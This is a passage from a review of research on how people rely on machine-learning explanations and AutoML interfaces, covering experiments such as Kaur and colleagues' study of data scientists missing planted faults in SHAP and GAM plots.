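The added information therefore improves on the original 55 only if at least 43 of the 80 are sound. The first outcome in the table is the best possible because reviewers deploy every sound model.

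Even that outcome may not be worthwhile, because it saves 40 sound models from rejection but puts 25 additional flawed ones into use. If deploying a flawed model is more than 1.6 times as harmful as rejecting a sound one, the company was better off with the basic packet. The ratio could easily be higher for a model that decides on loans.

### Clear models and overpriced apartments

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested what people do when a model is wrong. In four preregistered experiments, 3,800 lay people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression. Some participants saw a "clear" model that showed its coefficients, and others saw a "black box" that showed only predictions. The model used either two features or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments and, for nearly all of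 them, the same rounded predictions, so the comparison isolates the effect of the presentation.

The two-feature model was

$$\text{price} = 350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + 1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - 260{,}000$$

The model ignores the number of bedrooms. It predicts a price of \$1,516,000 for an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, which is far too high. The experiment tested whether people would notice the error.

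Participants who saw the clear two-feature model were the best at predicting its output. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than others did the eight-feature black box. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people with a clear model corrected the model's price less than those with a black box did.

In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, this gap was roughly \$37,000, or about 0.2 standard deviations, judging by the published analysis of variance. The gap was 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations in the second and fourth experiments, but it did not appear reliably for a less unusual apartment with two bathrooms.

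The first experiment also shows why a questionnaire can't replace a measure of behaviour. Participants reported a quarter of a point more confidence, on a five-point scale, in the clear two-feature model than in the eight-feature black box, yet they followed both equally closely. The second experiment did not reproduce the difference in confidence.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients distracted people from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the clear model no longer did any harm. In the fourth, some participants saw a message about the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, which removed the gap for the apartment described above. The gap also shrank for an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, but it is unclear from the data whether it closed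 completely.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides most remedies for over-reliance into two groups: getting people to consider the evidence for themselves, and helping them understand the system. The apartment experiments support the first approach. People were better at catching the model's mistakes when they thought about the apartment first or were shown what was odd about it, but understanding the model better did not help.

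This finding doesn't apply directly to data scientists. The participants judged one apartment at a time and had no reason to look for faults in the formula. The researchers, who did have a reason, read the coefficients, saw that the model overvalued extra bathrooms, and designed the trick apartments accordingly, which they say would have been harder with a black box. A data scientist who searches a pipeline for faults before deployment is in a similar position to the researchers.

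### Whether people choose the model at all

People can also rely on algorithms too little. Many are reluctant to use an algorithm even when it predicts better than they do, which is called algorithm aversion. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) tested whether seeing a model's logic reduces this reluctance. In their preregistered study, 280 participants recruited online predicted hourly bike rentals for a bonus of up to £5. The model was a GAM with an average error of about 80 bikes, and about half of the participants saw its curves before they started.

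Before making 20 predictions, 180 of the participants decided once whether to use the model. Some had to accept its predictions unchanged, and others could adjust each one by up to 50 bikes. The remaining 100 didn't make this decision and could change the predictions freely.

| | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| Did not see the curves | 60.2% |
| Saw the curves | 63.9% |
| Could not adjust predictions | 51.1% |
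| Could adjust predictions by up to 50 bikes | 73.9% |

Permission to adjust made a clear difference, but seeing the curves did not. The data are compatible with anything from an 11-point fall to an 18-point rise from the curves, so a modest benefit remains possible. Average errors were slightly lower with the curves, at 109 bikes against 116, but this difference was not significant either. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that a study would need 1,289 participants to detect an effect of that size reliably.

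About three quarters of all participants predicted less accurately than the model. Yet almost half of those who couldn't adjust its predictions chose not to use it, and most of them probably lost money as a result.

The increase of 4 percentage points from seeing the curves is much smaller than the 65 points in the AutoML experiment. One likely reason is that each of Bohlen and colleagues' participants saw only one version and could not compare it with one that had less information. The two studies also differ in task, participants and payment, so it is impossible to say how much the lack of comparison contributed.

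*Knowing (Not) to Know* reports stronger reactions in two experiments with professionals who had relevant work experience, though not in data science. In the first, 149 German estate agents decided for each apartment whether to predict the listing price themselves or delegate the prediction to an AI without seeing its answer. Agents who had first studied SHAP plots of the AI's overall logic delegated 54 per cent of cases, compared with 41 per cent among the others. Their average error over all cases was also lower, at about €184,000 compared with about €335,000.

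The plots lowered the agents' confidence in their own estimates but did not significantly change their opinion of the AI's accuracy. Without the plots, agents expected to get 54 per cent of prices right to within 10 per cent, but managed 11 per cent. With the plots, they expected to get 44 per cent right. Reliance on the AI thus rose without a measurable rise in trust in it, so a trust questionnaire would have missed the increase.

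In the second experiment, 200 finance and insurance workers predicted whether borrowers would repay loans. The plots raised delegation from 53.5 to 59.1 per cent and correct predictions from 63.2 to 66.0 per cent. The plots also lowered participants' confidence in their own judgement, more on loans that people find hard (6.5 points) than on easier ones (3.6 points).

This is the best evidence here that a global explanation can improve what experienced people do. But the AI was sound in both experiments. In the first, the AI alone would have had an average error of about €114,000, so almost anything that made the agents delegate more would have helped. If the AI had been flawed, the same loss of self-confidence could have led people to rely on it too much.

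### Averages over many studies

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies of AI systems in general. They found a correlation of about 0.19 between explainability and trust, so one accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in the other. Results varied widely between studies. A third of the studies measured trust through interviews or observation, and it is unclear how these yielded a correlation. The figure is therefore rough, but it gives no reason to expect jumps as large as the one among the 20 students.

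Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled experiments that measured correct decisions rather than trust. People who received an AI's predictions with explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help, but only 0.09 better than people who received the predictions alone. If individual scores typically vary by 15 percentage points around the average, the 0.09 difference is between one and two extra correct decisions in a hundred.

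Even this small benefit may be an overestimate. It was 0.05 and not significant in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, and 0.28 in those with the highest. The benefit did not differ significantly between feature attributions (such as SHAP), examples and counterfactuals, which describe what would have to change for a different prediction.

Haag also excluded every experiment in which the same people worked with several versions, because what they learn from one version carries over to the next. The AutoML experiment used this design.

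An average over all decisions can hide opposite effects on how people treat correct and wrong AI advice, so the most useful new experiments report the two separately. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations reduced under-reliance, raising the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. They did not reduce over-reliance, as the share of wrong advice that people overrode went from 40.0 to 37.7 per cent, a change well within chance.

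In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), much of the extra reliance on the AI occurred in cases where it was wrong, and accuracy did not meaningfully change. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) showed participants a question, then the AI's answer, then an explanation. Accuracy was 49.8 per cent after the answer and 48.8 per cent after the explanation, although participants knew that the AI had been right about 76 per cent of the time. Their confidence still rose over the three steps. The sample was small, about 27 people judging by the test statistics.

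In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), people who trusted the AI more also relied on it more, including when their own first answer had been right and the AI's was wrong. Higher trust therefore doesn't show that people are relying on an AI appropriately.

### Should transparency raise trust?

Drozdal and colleagues start from what they call an informational view of trust: knowing more about how a system works and what it produced should increase trust in it, and knowing less should reduce it. This makes sense when the doubt comes from ignorance. Someone who doesn't know what a tool did to the data has good reason to refuse its model, and an explanation removes that reason unless it reveals something alarming.

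The proviso is needed because an accurate account of a bad model ought to reduce trust. Atf and Lewis quote a similar reply from Cynthia Rudin and colleagues, who argue for interpretable models. They write that such models may just as well create distrust, and "simply allow users to discern whether to trust them". On this view, explanations fail if they raise trust in bad models as well as good ones.

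Atf and Lewis also borrow a distinction between "trust enforcement", which presents selected information to create an impression, and "trust empowerment", which provides everything relevant and lets people decide. Both additions in the AutoML experiment were honest information. But if a company tested ten new charts with a trust questionnaire and kept the highest rated, it would drop any chart that was good at exposing faults.

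Supporters of the informational view can answer that data scientists reject too many sound models, so a general rise in trust would still do more good than harm. The bike rental results show that such under-reliance exists. Whether it exists among AutoML users depends on how many of the models they reject are sound, and on how harmful it is to reject a sound model compared with deploying a flawed one. After the basic packet, 17 of the 20 students refused to deploy a pipeline, which may have been excessive caution or good judgement about loans.

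A chart's usefulness also depends largely on whether it looks different when something is wrong. In the churn example, a distribution chart could expose the leak in "final bill sent". A feature-engineering diagram would look much the same with or without the leaky column, apart from suspiciously high accuracies. The diagram could raise trust as much as the chart, or more, while giving the analyst far less information for judging the model.

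### An experiment that would decide

A better experiment would recruit working data scientists and show each only one version of an interface. One group would get a basic interface, a second would get the added information, and a third would get a decorative diagram of the same size that is identical for every pipeline. If the diagram raised trust as much as the added information did, the content of that information would not be the cause.

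Each participant would review eight pipelines, four sound and four with a planted fault, without knowing how many were flawed. The faults should vary, for example a column that leaks the target, customers who appear in both the training and the test data, and missing values filled in badly. All eight pipelines should have similar scores so that participants can't sort them by accuracy alone. Studies of interpretability tools have given data scientists manipulated explanations, so planting faults for professionals is feasible.

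Participants would deploy or reject each pipeline and earn a bonus that depends on the outcome, with a larger penalty for deploying a flawed pipeline than for rejecting a sound one. They should be able to open the data and rerun the model. They would have to name the fault when they reject a pipeline, to distinguish people who found it from people who were just suspicious. The trust questionnaire would come last so that it doesn't influence the decisions.

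The main result would be each person's deployment rate for sound pipelines minus their rate for flawed ones. If the informational view is right but the information only reassures people, both rates would rise and the difference would stay the same. If the information helps people tell sound pipelines from flawed ones, the difference would grow, even if average trust fell.

If this difference varies between participants with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, detecting a 20-point improvement with a probability of 80 per cent would take about 63 people per group, or 189 in total. Detecting a 10-point improvement would take four times as many. A study with 189 participants is feasible, given that *Knowing (Not) to Know* recruited 149 estate agents through partner companies.

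Half of the pipelines in this experiment would be flawed, which is probably a higher share than data scientists see at work. Participants who found two faults early would start to look harder than they normally do, so the experiment could underestimate the over-reliance rate. The researchers could check this by giving some participants only one flawed pipeline, placed last, after seven sound ones.

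## How data scientists use interpretability tools on flawed models

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed 11 data scientists using GAM or SHAP plots to examine an income model with planted faults, then surveyed 197 people about the same data and models. Much like AutoML users, the participants had to judge a model they had not built, though the study did not involve AutoML. Most of them missed most of the faults but felt confident that they understood the plots.

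### Eleven data scientists and six problems

Kaur and colleagues interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about problems in their daily work. They built these problems into a test that uses the Adult Income dataset, a public table from the 1994 US census. The model in the test uses features such as age, education and occupation to predict whether a person earned more than \$50,000.

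The researchers recruited the 11 participants through a mailing list at a large technology company. Each participant received a notebook with the data, a trained model and its plots, along with a printed tutorial. Six worked with a GAM from the open-source package InterpretML, and five with SHAP plots of a boosted-tree model. The models were about equally accurate, at 90.7 and 90.4 per cent on test data. Participants explored the notebook and then answered ten questions, six of which were about the problems. They got credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion, or for asking for more tests.

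| Problem | What participants faced | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Age replaced with 38, the average, for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." listed as different employers | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Education recorded in two columns | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly hours cut into 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and 90+ | 3 of 11 |
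| Outdated data | A question about whether the 1994 model would work today | 10 of 11 |
| Too few examples | A request to improve the model using 20 misclassified people | 8 of 11 |

Kaur and colleagues report that participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems on average (the counts in the table give 2.6). Even this average overstates how well they did, because 18 of the 29 detections concern the last two problems, where the question itself pointed to the difficulty. For example, asking whether a model from 1994 still works hints that it doesn't. The other four problems were in the data, and participants had to spot them while answering an ordinary question, such as how age relates to income. They noticed these problems in 11 of 44 chances, or a quarter of the time.

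Participants rated their confidence that they understood the plots at 5.6 out of 7, and their confidence that the explanations were reasonable at 5.0. Average confidence fell below 5 only on the question about the 20 misclassified people. Participants were less confident when a task was visibly difficult, but a fault hidden in a plot hardly affected their confidence.

### The false spike at age 38

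The spike has the same cause as the peak at 40 in the churn example, where the system filled in missing monthly charges. Kaur and colleagues filled in the age 38 only for people with high incomes, so that age became more strongly associated with high income. If 1,000 people in the table really are 38, and 300 of them are high earners, changing the ages of 1,000 other high earners to 38 produces 2,000 people of that age, 1,300 of them high earners. The share of high earners at 38 jumps from 30 to 65 per cent, while the shares at 37 and 39 barely change. A model trained on this table learns to predict a higher chance of high income at exactly 38.

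The model would then overestimate the chance of a high income for people who really are 38. A test set taken from the same table contains the same false ages, so the fault can improve the test score, like the "final bill sent" column in the churn example. But the plot of age shows a sharp spike at 38.

Some kinds of GAM can hide the effect of replacing missing values with the average. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) compared several kinds on data from intensive-care patients, in which missing values for a measure of oxygen uptake had been replaced with the average, 332. GAMs built from trees showed an anomaly at that value, but two smoother kinds did not. InterpretML builds its GAMs from trees, so Kaur and colleagues' participants had a kind that can reveal this problem.

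Seven of the 11 participants still raised no concern. One GAM user saw that age 38 had the strongest positive influence on income and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." A SHAP user, who gave the highest possible confidence ratings, ran some tests on the data and concluded, "Test of means says the same thing as SHAP about Age. All's good!"

The SHAP user's check could not expose the fault because it compared average incomes in the same faulty table. Counting the people of each age would have worked better, because the table in the example above has about twice as many people aged 38 as aged 37, which is hard to explain in a census.

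### Real and scrambled explanations

The survey tested whether people respond to what an explanation contains or just to having one. Kaur and colleagues advertised it on the company's mailing lists and on social media, and accepted people who rated their machine-learning experience at 3 or more out of 7. Participants took about 44 minutes on average. Each saw one of four versions:

| | Real explanations | Scrambled explanations |
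|---|---|---|
| GAM | 49 people | 51 people |
| SHAP | 51 people | 46 people |

For the scrambled versions, the researchers rearranged the feature names so that the least influential features appeared most important, and vice versa. The models in all four versions came from the same flawed table, so even the real explanations described a model that needed repair before use.

Scrambling clearly lowered people's confidence that the model was reasonable, with both GAM and SHAP. It did not significantly change how reasonable they found the explanations, how often they voiced suspicions, or how ready they considered the model for deployment. Overall, 18.3 per cent rated the model's readiness low, 14.2 per cent were neutral, and about two thirds considered it ready.

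Scrambling the explanations may still have had a small effect on readiness ratings. With about 100 people in each group, the survey had roughly an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations and could easily have missed a smaller one. People who were less confident in the model also tended to rate it as less ready. But scrambling is a drastic change, and if an explanation tool is useful, people's ratings ought to differ greatly between a real ranking and an inverted one.

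Participants with GAM plots read them more accurately than those with SHAP plots, felt more confident in their understanding and reported less mental effort. When the explanations were scrambled, GAM users were more sceptical of the model than SHAP users. These results favour InterpretML's GAM plots, but the SHAP package's plots explained a different model, so the results don't show which features of the plots made the difference.

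Reading a value off a plot is easier than knowing what the value means. Kaur and colleagues asked participants to describe the plots' axes, one of which shows a score for each feature's contribution. The table shows how well participants described this axis for three kinds of plot.

| Description | Plot of one prediction | Plot of one feature | Plot of the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
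| Partly accurate | 16.4% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| Only repeated the axis title | 23.4% | 43.0% | 48.2% |
| Showed no understanding | 54.6% | 47.6% | 48.0% |

Many of those who showed no understanding thought the scores were the model's predictions or the true outcomes. A reader who takes the scores for true outcomes will mistake the spike for a fact about 38-year-olds, when the plot only shows what the model learned about them.

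*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes attaching a card to SHAP output to help readers check whether their intuitive interpretation is justified for the given model. The paper illustrates the idea with an invented doctor. The card can only help people who read and understand it, and the survey participants already had access to a tutorial that explained the scores.

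### Why the plots reassured people

Kaur and colleagues describe most participants' behaviour as misuse. People took the plots at face value instead of using them to look for problems. Some treated the mere existence of a chart as a reason to trust the model. One participant had never seen a tool display a model in this way and said, "It's very transparent, and that makes me trust it more".

People also made up stories to fit the plots. One survey participant approved of the model because it gave widowed people a higher chance of a large income, reasoning that they are more likely to inherit. Another, who saw scrambled SHAP explanations, wrote that a high income for a married, college-educated person with a full-time job "makes actual sense". Most adults have opinions about who earns a lot, so they can explain almost any ranking of these features. Scrambled explanations of factory sensor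 readings might raise more suspicion, because fewer people could think of a story to fit them.

Some data scientists also trusted the tools because they were popular. One SHAP user reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". Another did not fully understand SHAP values, but assumed that the tool displayed them for a reason. Wide use is some evidence that the software calculates SHAP values correctly, but it is not evidence about whether a particular model learned from faulty data.

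Two of the 11 participants had the opposite problem, disuse of the tools. One complained that the GAM tool offered a visualisation without any interpretation. The other struggled to understand how SHAP calculated its scores, wanted to check every answer, and eventually gave up on the tool. Their doubts were reasonable, but someone who stops looking at the plots won't see the chart that contains the spike.

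A minority of survey participants used the plots as intended. One asked "what the heck is happening with the 37/38 year olds?", and another questioned whether a lender should treat married and single people differently. This group tended to advise customers against deploying the model.

### Whether experience helps

In the survey, people who had worked with machine learning for longer, or who used it more in their daily work, read the plots more accurately. People with longer experience and people who read the plots more accurately also tended to give the model lower readiness ratings, which were better because the model was flawed.

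The relationship is weak, however. Experience had a correlation of −0.17 with confidence in the explanations and −0.27 with confidence in the model, so it accounts for about 3 and 7 per cent of the variation. Kaur and colleagues had not planned these analyses. The survey also included no sound model, so it can't show whether experienced people recognised this model's faults or would have been equally cautious about a good one. Individual responses varied a lot. A participant with two months of experience worried about the spike in age, while one with four years saw no "red flags" in scrambled explanations.

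A newer study makes the benefit of experience look more doubtful. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists use SHAP to explore data on Titanic passengers. The novices studied every plot closely and treated SHAP's output as the truth. The experts skimmed the plots, compared them with what they already knew and often wrote their own code instead. Several experts blamed SHAP for problems that lay in the data or the model. Only two distinguished these problems from faults in SHAP and recognised that the plots had helped to expose them.

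On ten questions about the data and model, the novices scored 80.9 per cent and the experts 74.2 per cent. This gap could easily arise by chance in such small groups, but the result is no evidence that the experts understood the model better. Both groups rated their confidence at about 6 out of 7. All the participants were aged 21 to 30, so none had decades of practice.

Naqvi and colleagues' first call for participants drew 400 people with high scores on a test of AI knowledge. Most of those interviewed knew much less than their scores suggested and were using generative AI during the study. The researchers discarded this round and recruited again through university newsletters, professional groups and personal networks. Online surveys that rely on people's own ratings of their experience, without an interview, have little protection against this problem.

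### Settling for a good-enough answer

In two later papers, Kaur and other co-authors tried to explain why people accept odd plots so readily. *Sensible AI* (Kaur, Adar and colleagues, 2022) applies sensemaking, a theory from organisational research of how people give meaning to surprising events. According to this theory, people look for an explanation that is plausible enough to let them carry on, and rarely search further for the accurate one. The participant who didn't know why 38 mattered but decided that it "makes sense" fits this description well.

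The theory also suggests that explanations do harm when they arrive before people have thought about the model themselves. Kaur and colleagues therefore recommend that team members review a prediction separately before discussing it, and that tools show similar cases with different predictions. They did not test these ideas on users. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' apartment experiments offer some support, because the clear model did no harm when people had first written down their own price estimates.

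In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) tested bounded rationality, the related idea that people have limited time, information and attention, so they often choose an option that meets their standards without comparing all the alternatives. The preregistered experiment used the income data again, with the false spike at 38 and the two education columns. The 119 machine-learning practitioners answered five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model, such as which age range was most likely to have a high income.

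One group received a model without ready-made explanation plots and had to write code to produce most of them. Two groups received GAM or SHAP plots, and two used interactive tools, Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard and Google's What-If Tool.

| Group | People | Average time (minutes) | Mental effort (1 to 7) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ready-made plots | 25 | 19.7 | 4.2 | 59% |
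| GAM plots | 24 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 44% |
| SHAP plots | 25 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 42% |
| Explanation Dashboard | 22 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 41% |
| What-If Tool | 23 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 42% |

Two of the five options in each question counted as correct, so random guessing would have scored 40 per cent. People with ready-made explanations scored barely higher, but they probably weren't guessing. Many participants chose wrong options that the researchers had written to match either whatever stood out most in a plot or a common assumption about income.

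The interactive tools were meant to encourage closer thought, but they took more effort than static plots and did not improve accuracy. Participants described them as difficult and burdensome, and one complained about the number of colours, words and switches on the screen.

This experiment doesn't show that data scientists would be better off without explanations. The group without ready-made plots could still make its own, and it received links, some code and optional hints, one of which contained a plot. Its members read more documentation and wrote more code than the others, and the work of producing a plot may have made them pay more attention to it. Data scientists who have to answer for a model would also have more reason to take their time than these participants did. Everyone received the same \$25 gift card whatever their score, so people with finished plots had little reason to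 spend more than four minutes on the questions.

Experienced participants still settled for plausible answers, although they were slightly less likely to choose the one that merely looked obvious in a plot. Participants who answered more accurately were less confident in their answers and more inclined to think that the data contained errors. In the 2020 survey, by contrast, those who answered more accurately were more confident that they understood the plots. One possible reason is that the earlier questions mostly tested whether people could read plots, while the later ones also required them to reason about the model. People's confidence may be a fair guide to how well they read plots but a poor guide to how well they reason about a model.

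### What observation adds, and its limits

Card sorts and interviews can establish that data scientists want explanations of a model's behaviour, but it takes observation to show whether they can use them. If Kaur and colleagues had only asked the 11 participants how well they understood the plots, the tools would have looked successful. Because the researchers knew where the model's faults were, they could count who noticed them. Having participants think aloud also revealed why people missed the faults, which a deployment rating can't do.

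Eleven people are enough to show that working data scientists can miss such faults, but too few to estimate how often. Four detections out of 11 are compatible with a true detection rate anywhere between about 11 and 69 per cent. The participants in this part of the study also all came from one company's mailing list, and its employees may share training and tools. The survey is less restricted because it also recruited on social media, but the researchers don't break down its results by source.

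A greater limitation is that the 2024 experiment reuses the same table and the same spike. A familiar subject makes it easy to invent an explanation for a strange pattern, but it could also help people notice that something is wrong. Neither study tested a leaked column like the one in the churn example, duplicate customers in the training and test data, or a near-tie between candidates. The results therefore don't establish one detection in four as a general rate for AutoML users.

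Participants also couldn't explore the data themselves to follow up a suspicion, as they might at work, because the survey showed them the results of exploration that others had already done. But the survey questions directed everyone's attention to the age plot, which a busy analyst might never open.

### Explanations inside a no-code tool

Newer software builds explanation methods into tools that require no programming. In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) tested an explanation module in DashAI, an open-source program for training models through a graphical interface. The module offers partial dependence plots, permutation importance and a version of SHAP. Ten novices and ten machine-learning experts used it in sessions of about an hour.

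All 20 participants could open the module and produce and analyse a permutation ranking. Eighteen managed the partial dependence plot and the comparison of all three methods, and 16 managed SHAP. The typical participant strongly agreed that the explanations were useful and accurate. Novices tended to give higher ratings than experts, who were more critical of the explanations' detail and completeness, but this difference was not statistically significant. Whether participants saw the three explanations one after another or all together made no clear difference.

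The test shows that people without programming skills can operate these methods, but not that the explanations helped them judge a model, because the researchers planted no faults. Every participant received explanations, so the test can't support the claim that explanations improved people's confidence or ability to predict what the model would do. The trust questionnaire also had low internal consistency (0.60, where 0.7 is the usual minimum).

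The high accuracy ratings deserve particular caution, because novices who have no other way to check a SHAP plot can only report whether it seems accurate. Kaur and colleagues found that even professional model builders took faulty patterns at face value, which should make designers worry most about novices.

### Language-model text beside the plots

Many people misread the plots, so another remedy is to have a language model explain them in words. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, tested this with 128 people recruited online and not selected for data science experience. Each person judged seven explanation plots, on subjects such as credit risk, bike rentals and product defects, with and without a text by GPT-5.6 Sol. The text described what the model does, how to read the plot and what the example meant in practice.

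| Statement rated from 1 to 5 | Plot alone | Plot with text |
|---|---|---|
| "I understand how the model works" | 3.61 | 3.96 |
| Trust in the model's prediction | 3.76 | 4.01 |

The increases in trust and perceived understanding were both statistically significant, and an earlier test of 63 people with texts by GPT-4o found similar increases. People who rarely used explanation tools gained the most. Almost all of the increase in trust was associated with the increase in perceived understanding.

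These findings are only about perceptions. Truss and colleagues did not test whether anyone could read the plots more accurately, and they did not include deliberately flawed models whose explanations should have lowered trust. Feeling that you understand can be weak evidence that you do, as Kaur and colleagues' participants showed. People spent only about 5 per cent longer on the pages with text, a difference that could be due to chance, so some may have skimmed the text.

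Part of the added trust may also come from favourable information in the texts. The language model had instructions to mention any relevant accuracy improvements. The text on product defects, for example, reported that heat maps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6 to 96.3 per cent. Such information could make people trust a prediction more without helping them read the heat map beside it.

The text could describe a spike at age 38 as a pattern that looks like a data error, or it could give a plausible reason why people earn more at that age. Which it does matters to a data scientist. *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (2024) showed that GPT-4 could describe GAM curves one at a time and point out anomalies. It once suggested that an odd pattern at very high levels of creatinine, a substance measured in blood tests, might be due to the small number of patients with such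 levels. That guess is sensible, but someone still has to check it against the data.

A more recent study, *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), measured detection directly. Researchers reversed the effect of one feature in each of eight models that predict death or disability. A language model that could only query the models found seven of the eight faults in all three attempts. It always missed the eighth, a reversed effect in a logistic regression that changed predictions for 18 per cent of patients, though by a fairly small amount. It also found an artificial drop in the predicted risk of death for patients with very high blood pressure, comparable to the spike in age. An audit script found all of these faults, including the one the language model missed.

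Searching for faults in this way looks like a more promising remedy for misuse than writing captions. A warning about age 38 would give the data scientist something specific to check before trying to explain the plot. However, these results only cover detection by software, so they don't show how often data scientists would follow up a correct warning or dismiss a false one.

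## User tests of interfaces that show the search

Four research interfaces published between 2019 and 2023 display the search for a model, including what the system tried, how each candidate scored and which parts of the search space it barely explored. GAM and SHAP plots, by contrast, describe one finished model. In user tests, people read the search displays accurately and mostly liked them, but the tests rarely checked whether anyone ended up with a better model.

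### Watching a search and stepping in

Wang, Ming and colleagues (2019) built *ATMSeer*, an interface for people who want to intervene while an AutoML system is running. They first interviewed six model developers, who wanted to influence what the system searches, how long it runs and which model they take at the end.

An overview panel shows the best score so far, the number of candidates and the share of algorithms tried. Next to it, users can open three levels of detail. The first shows a histogram of scores for each algorithm. The second splits an algorithm by its categorical settings, such as the kernel of a support vector machine, which determines the shapes of boundary the model can draw. The third plots each numerical setting against the score, with one dot per candidate. Users can pause the run, use the same charts to exclude an algorithm or narrow a setting's range, and then resume.

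An AutoML expert who worked with the team tried this on an artificial dataset with 1,000 rows. In the first 150 candidates, the system had tried extra-trees, a relative of the random forest, only three times, although their scores were close to the best. The expert restricted the search to extra-trees, and after 30 more candidates the best F1 score, which combines precision with the share of true cases found, had risen from 0.887 to 0.906. In the charts, one setting, the share of features considered at each split, then appeared to work best between 0.7 and 1. The expert's rule of thumb was about 0.3. After 50 more candidates in the narrower range, the best score was 0.922.

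For comparison, the team ran the system 20 times without intervention, with 250 candidates per run. Six runs passed 0.91 and none passed 0.92. This is good evidence that steering can help, but it comes from one expert and one dataset. With only 20 runs, the chance of an unaided run passing 0.92 could still be as high as 14 per cent. All the scores came from cross-validation, so it is unknown whether the steered model would have kept its lead on new data.

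The charts also helped explain why the system neglected extra-trees. On a similar dataset, the experts traced the neglect to the search strategy, which makes each combination of categorical settings compete separately for computing time, so algorithms with few such combinations get few tries.

The user test involved 13 graduate students who knew some machine learning but had never used AutoML. They used a table of loan applicants to search for a good model, then answered questions about a finished run of 200 candidate models. They got 99 of 104 factual answers right. Four of the five wrong or missing answers concerned numerical hyperparameters, and only seven students clicked on that level of detail.

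Eleven of the 13 participants were confident in the model they had selected, but Wang and colleagues don't report how good those models were. They chose not to compare the interface with a plainer one, arguing that this would be unfair because the plainer one lacks the information users need to make decisions. But only a comparison could show whether that information improves decisions. One of the researchers said in an MIT News article that people were "more likely to use AutoML" after seeing and controlling how it works, but a test with no comparison group can't establish that either.

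### Comparing whole pipelines

ATMSeer covers the model at the end of a pipeline but not the data preparation before it. In *AutoAIViz*, Weidele, Weisz and colleagues (2019) tested a display of the whole pipeline at IBM. The display draws each pipeline as a line running from left to right across a row of vertical axes. The first axes show which method the pipeline uses at each step, and the later ones show results such as prediction time and accuracy. Clicking a step opens more axes for its hyperparameters. A leaderboard appears underneath.

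Ten professional data scientists received little instruction and answered 17 questions about a run with 24 pipelines. One question asked for an opinion, and they gave 139 correct answers out of 160 on the other 16. Four people miscounted the steps in a pipeline because they mistook the result axes for steps. Hyperparameters again caused several errors.

One question, a matter of opinion, was which pipeline was best. Four people chose the one at the top of the leaderboard. Five chose a slightly less accurate pipeline that predicted twice as fast and had about half the disparity between groups of people. One chose a pipeline with no disparity, but its score on the accuracy measure (the area under the ROC curve) was 0.5, so it ranked cases no better than chance. Six people chose a pipeline using only the leaderboard, and nobody used only the new display. But participants mostly used the new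 display to answer questions about what the search had tried.

In a user test by Weidele and colleagues, participants rated their understanding of AutoML at 2.4 out of 5 before the session and 3.6 after it, a significant increase. Their trust rose from 2.7 to 3.3, which was not significant. The researchers suggest that a larger sample might have confirmed the rise in trust, but the data are compatible with anything from a slight fall to a rise of 1.4 points.

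AutoAIViz requires every pipeline to have the same number of steps. *PipelineProfiler* (Ono, Castelo and colleagues, 2020) removes this restriction so that users can compare pipelines of any shape, including those from different AutoML systems. Its main display is a matrix with one row per pipeline, one column per processing step or algorithm, and a mark wherever a pipeline uses that step or algorithm. Users can also merge several pipelines into one diagram, where colours show which parts differ.

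A bar above each column shows how strongly the use of that step correlates with the score:

$$r = \frac{\bar m_1 - \bar m_0}{s}\sqrt{\frac{n_1 n_0}{n^2}}$$

Here $\bar m_1$ is the average score of the $n_1$ pipelines with the step, $\bar m_0$ is the average score of the $n_0$ pipelines without it, $s$ is the standard deviation of all the scores and $n$ is the number of pipelines. If 10 of 20 churn pipelines rescale the columns and average 84.5 per cent accuracy, the other 10 average 83.5 per cent, and the standard deviation is one percentage point, the correlation is 0.5.

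That doesn't mean rescaling helps. If the search mostly happened to combine it with boosted trees, which are largely unaffected by the scale of a column, the bar for rescaling reflects the accuracy of the trees. The tool can also look for groups of steps that correlate with the score more strongly than any of their parts do, but this doesn't remove the problem.

The developer of AlphaD3M, an AutoML system, used the matrix to find out why it did badly on one dataset, where its best pipeline ranked 18th with an accuracy of 0.79. The best pipelines from rival systems selected a subset of the features, but AlphaD3M's did not. Its pipelines also wasted about ten seconds each converting text categories, although every column was numeric. After the developer fixed both problems and gave priority to promising steps, AlphaD3M ranked first with an accuracy of 0.88. Because the developer had studied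 the winning pipelines for that dataset, this large improvement is weak evidence of how the new version performs on others.

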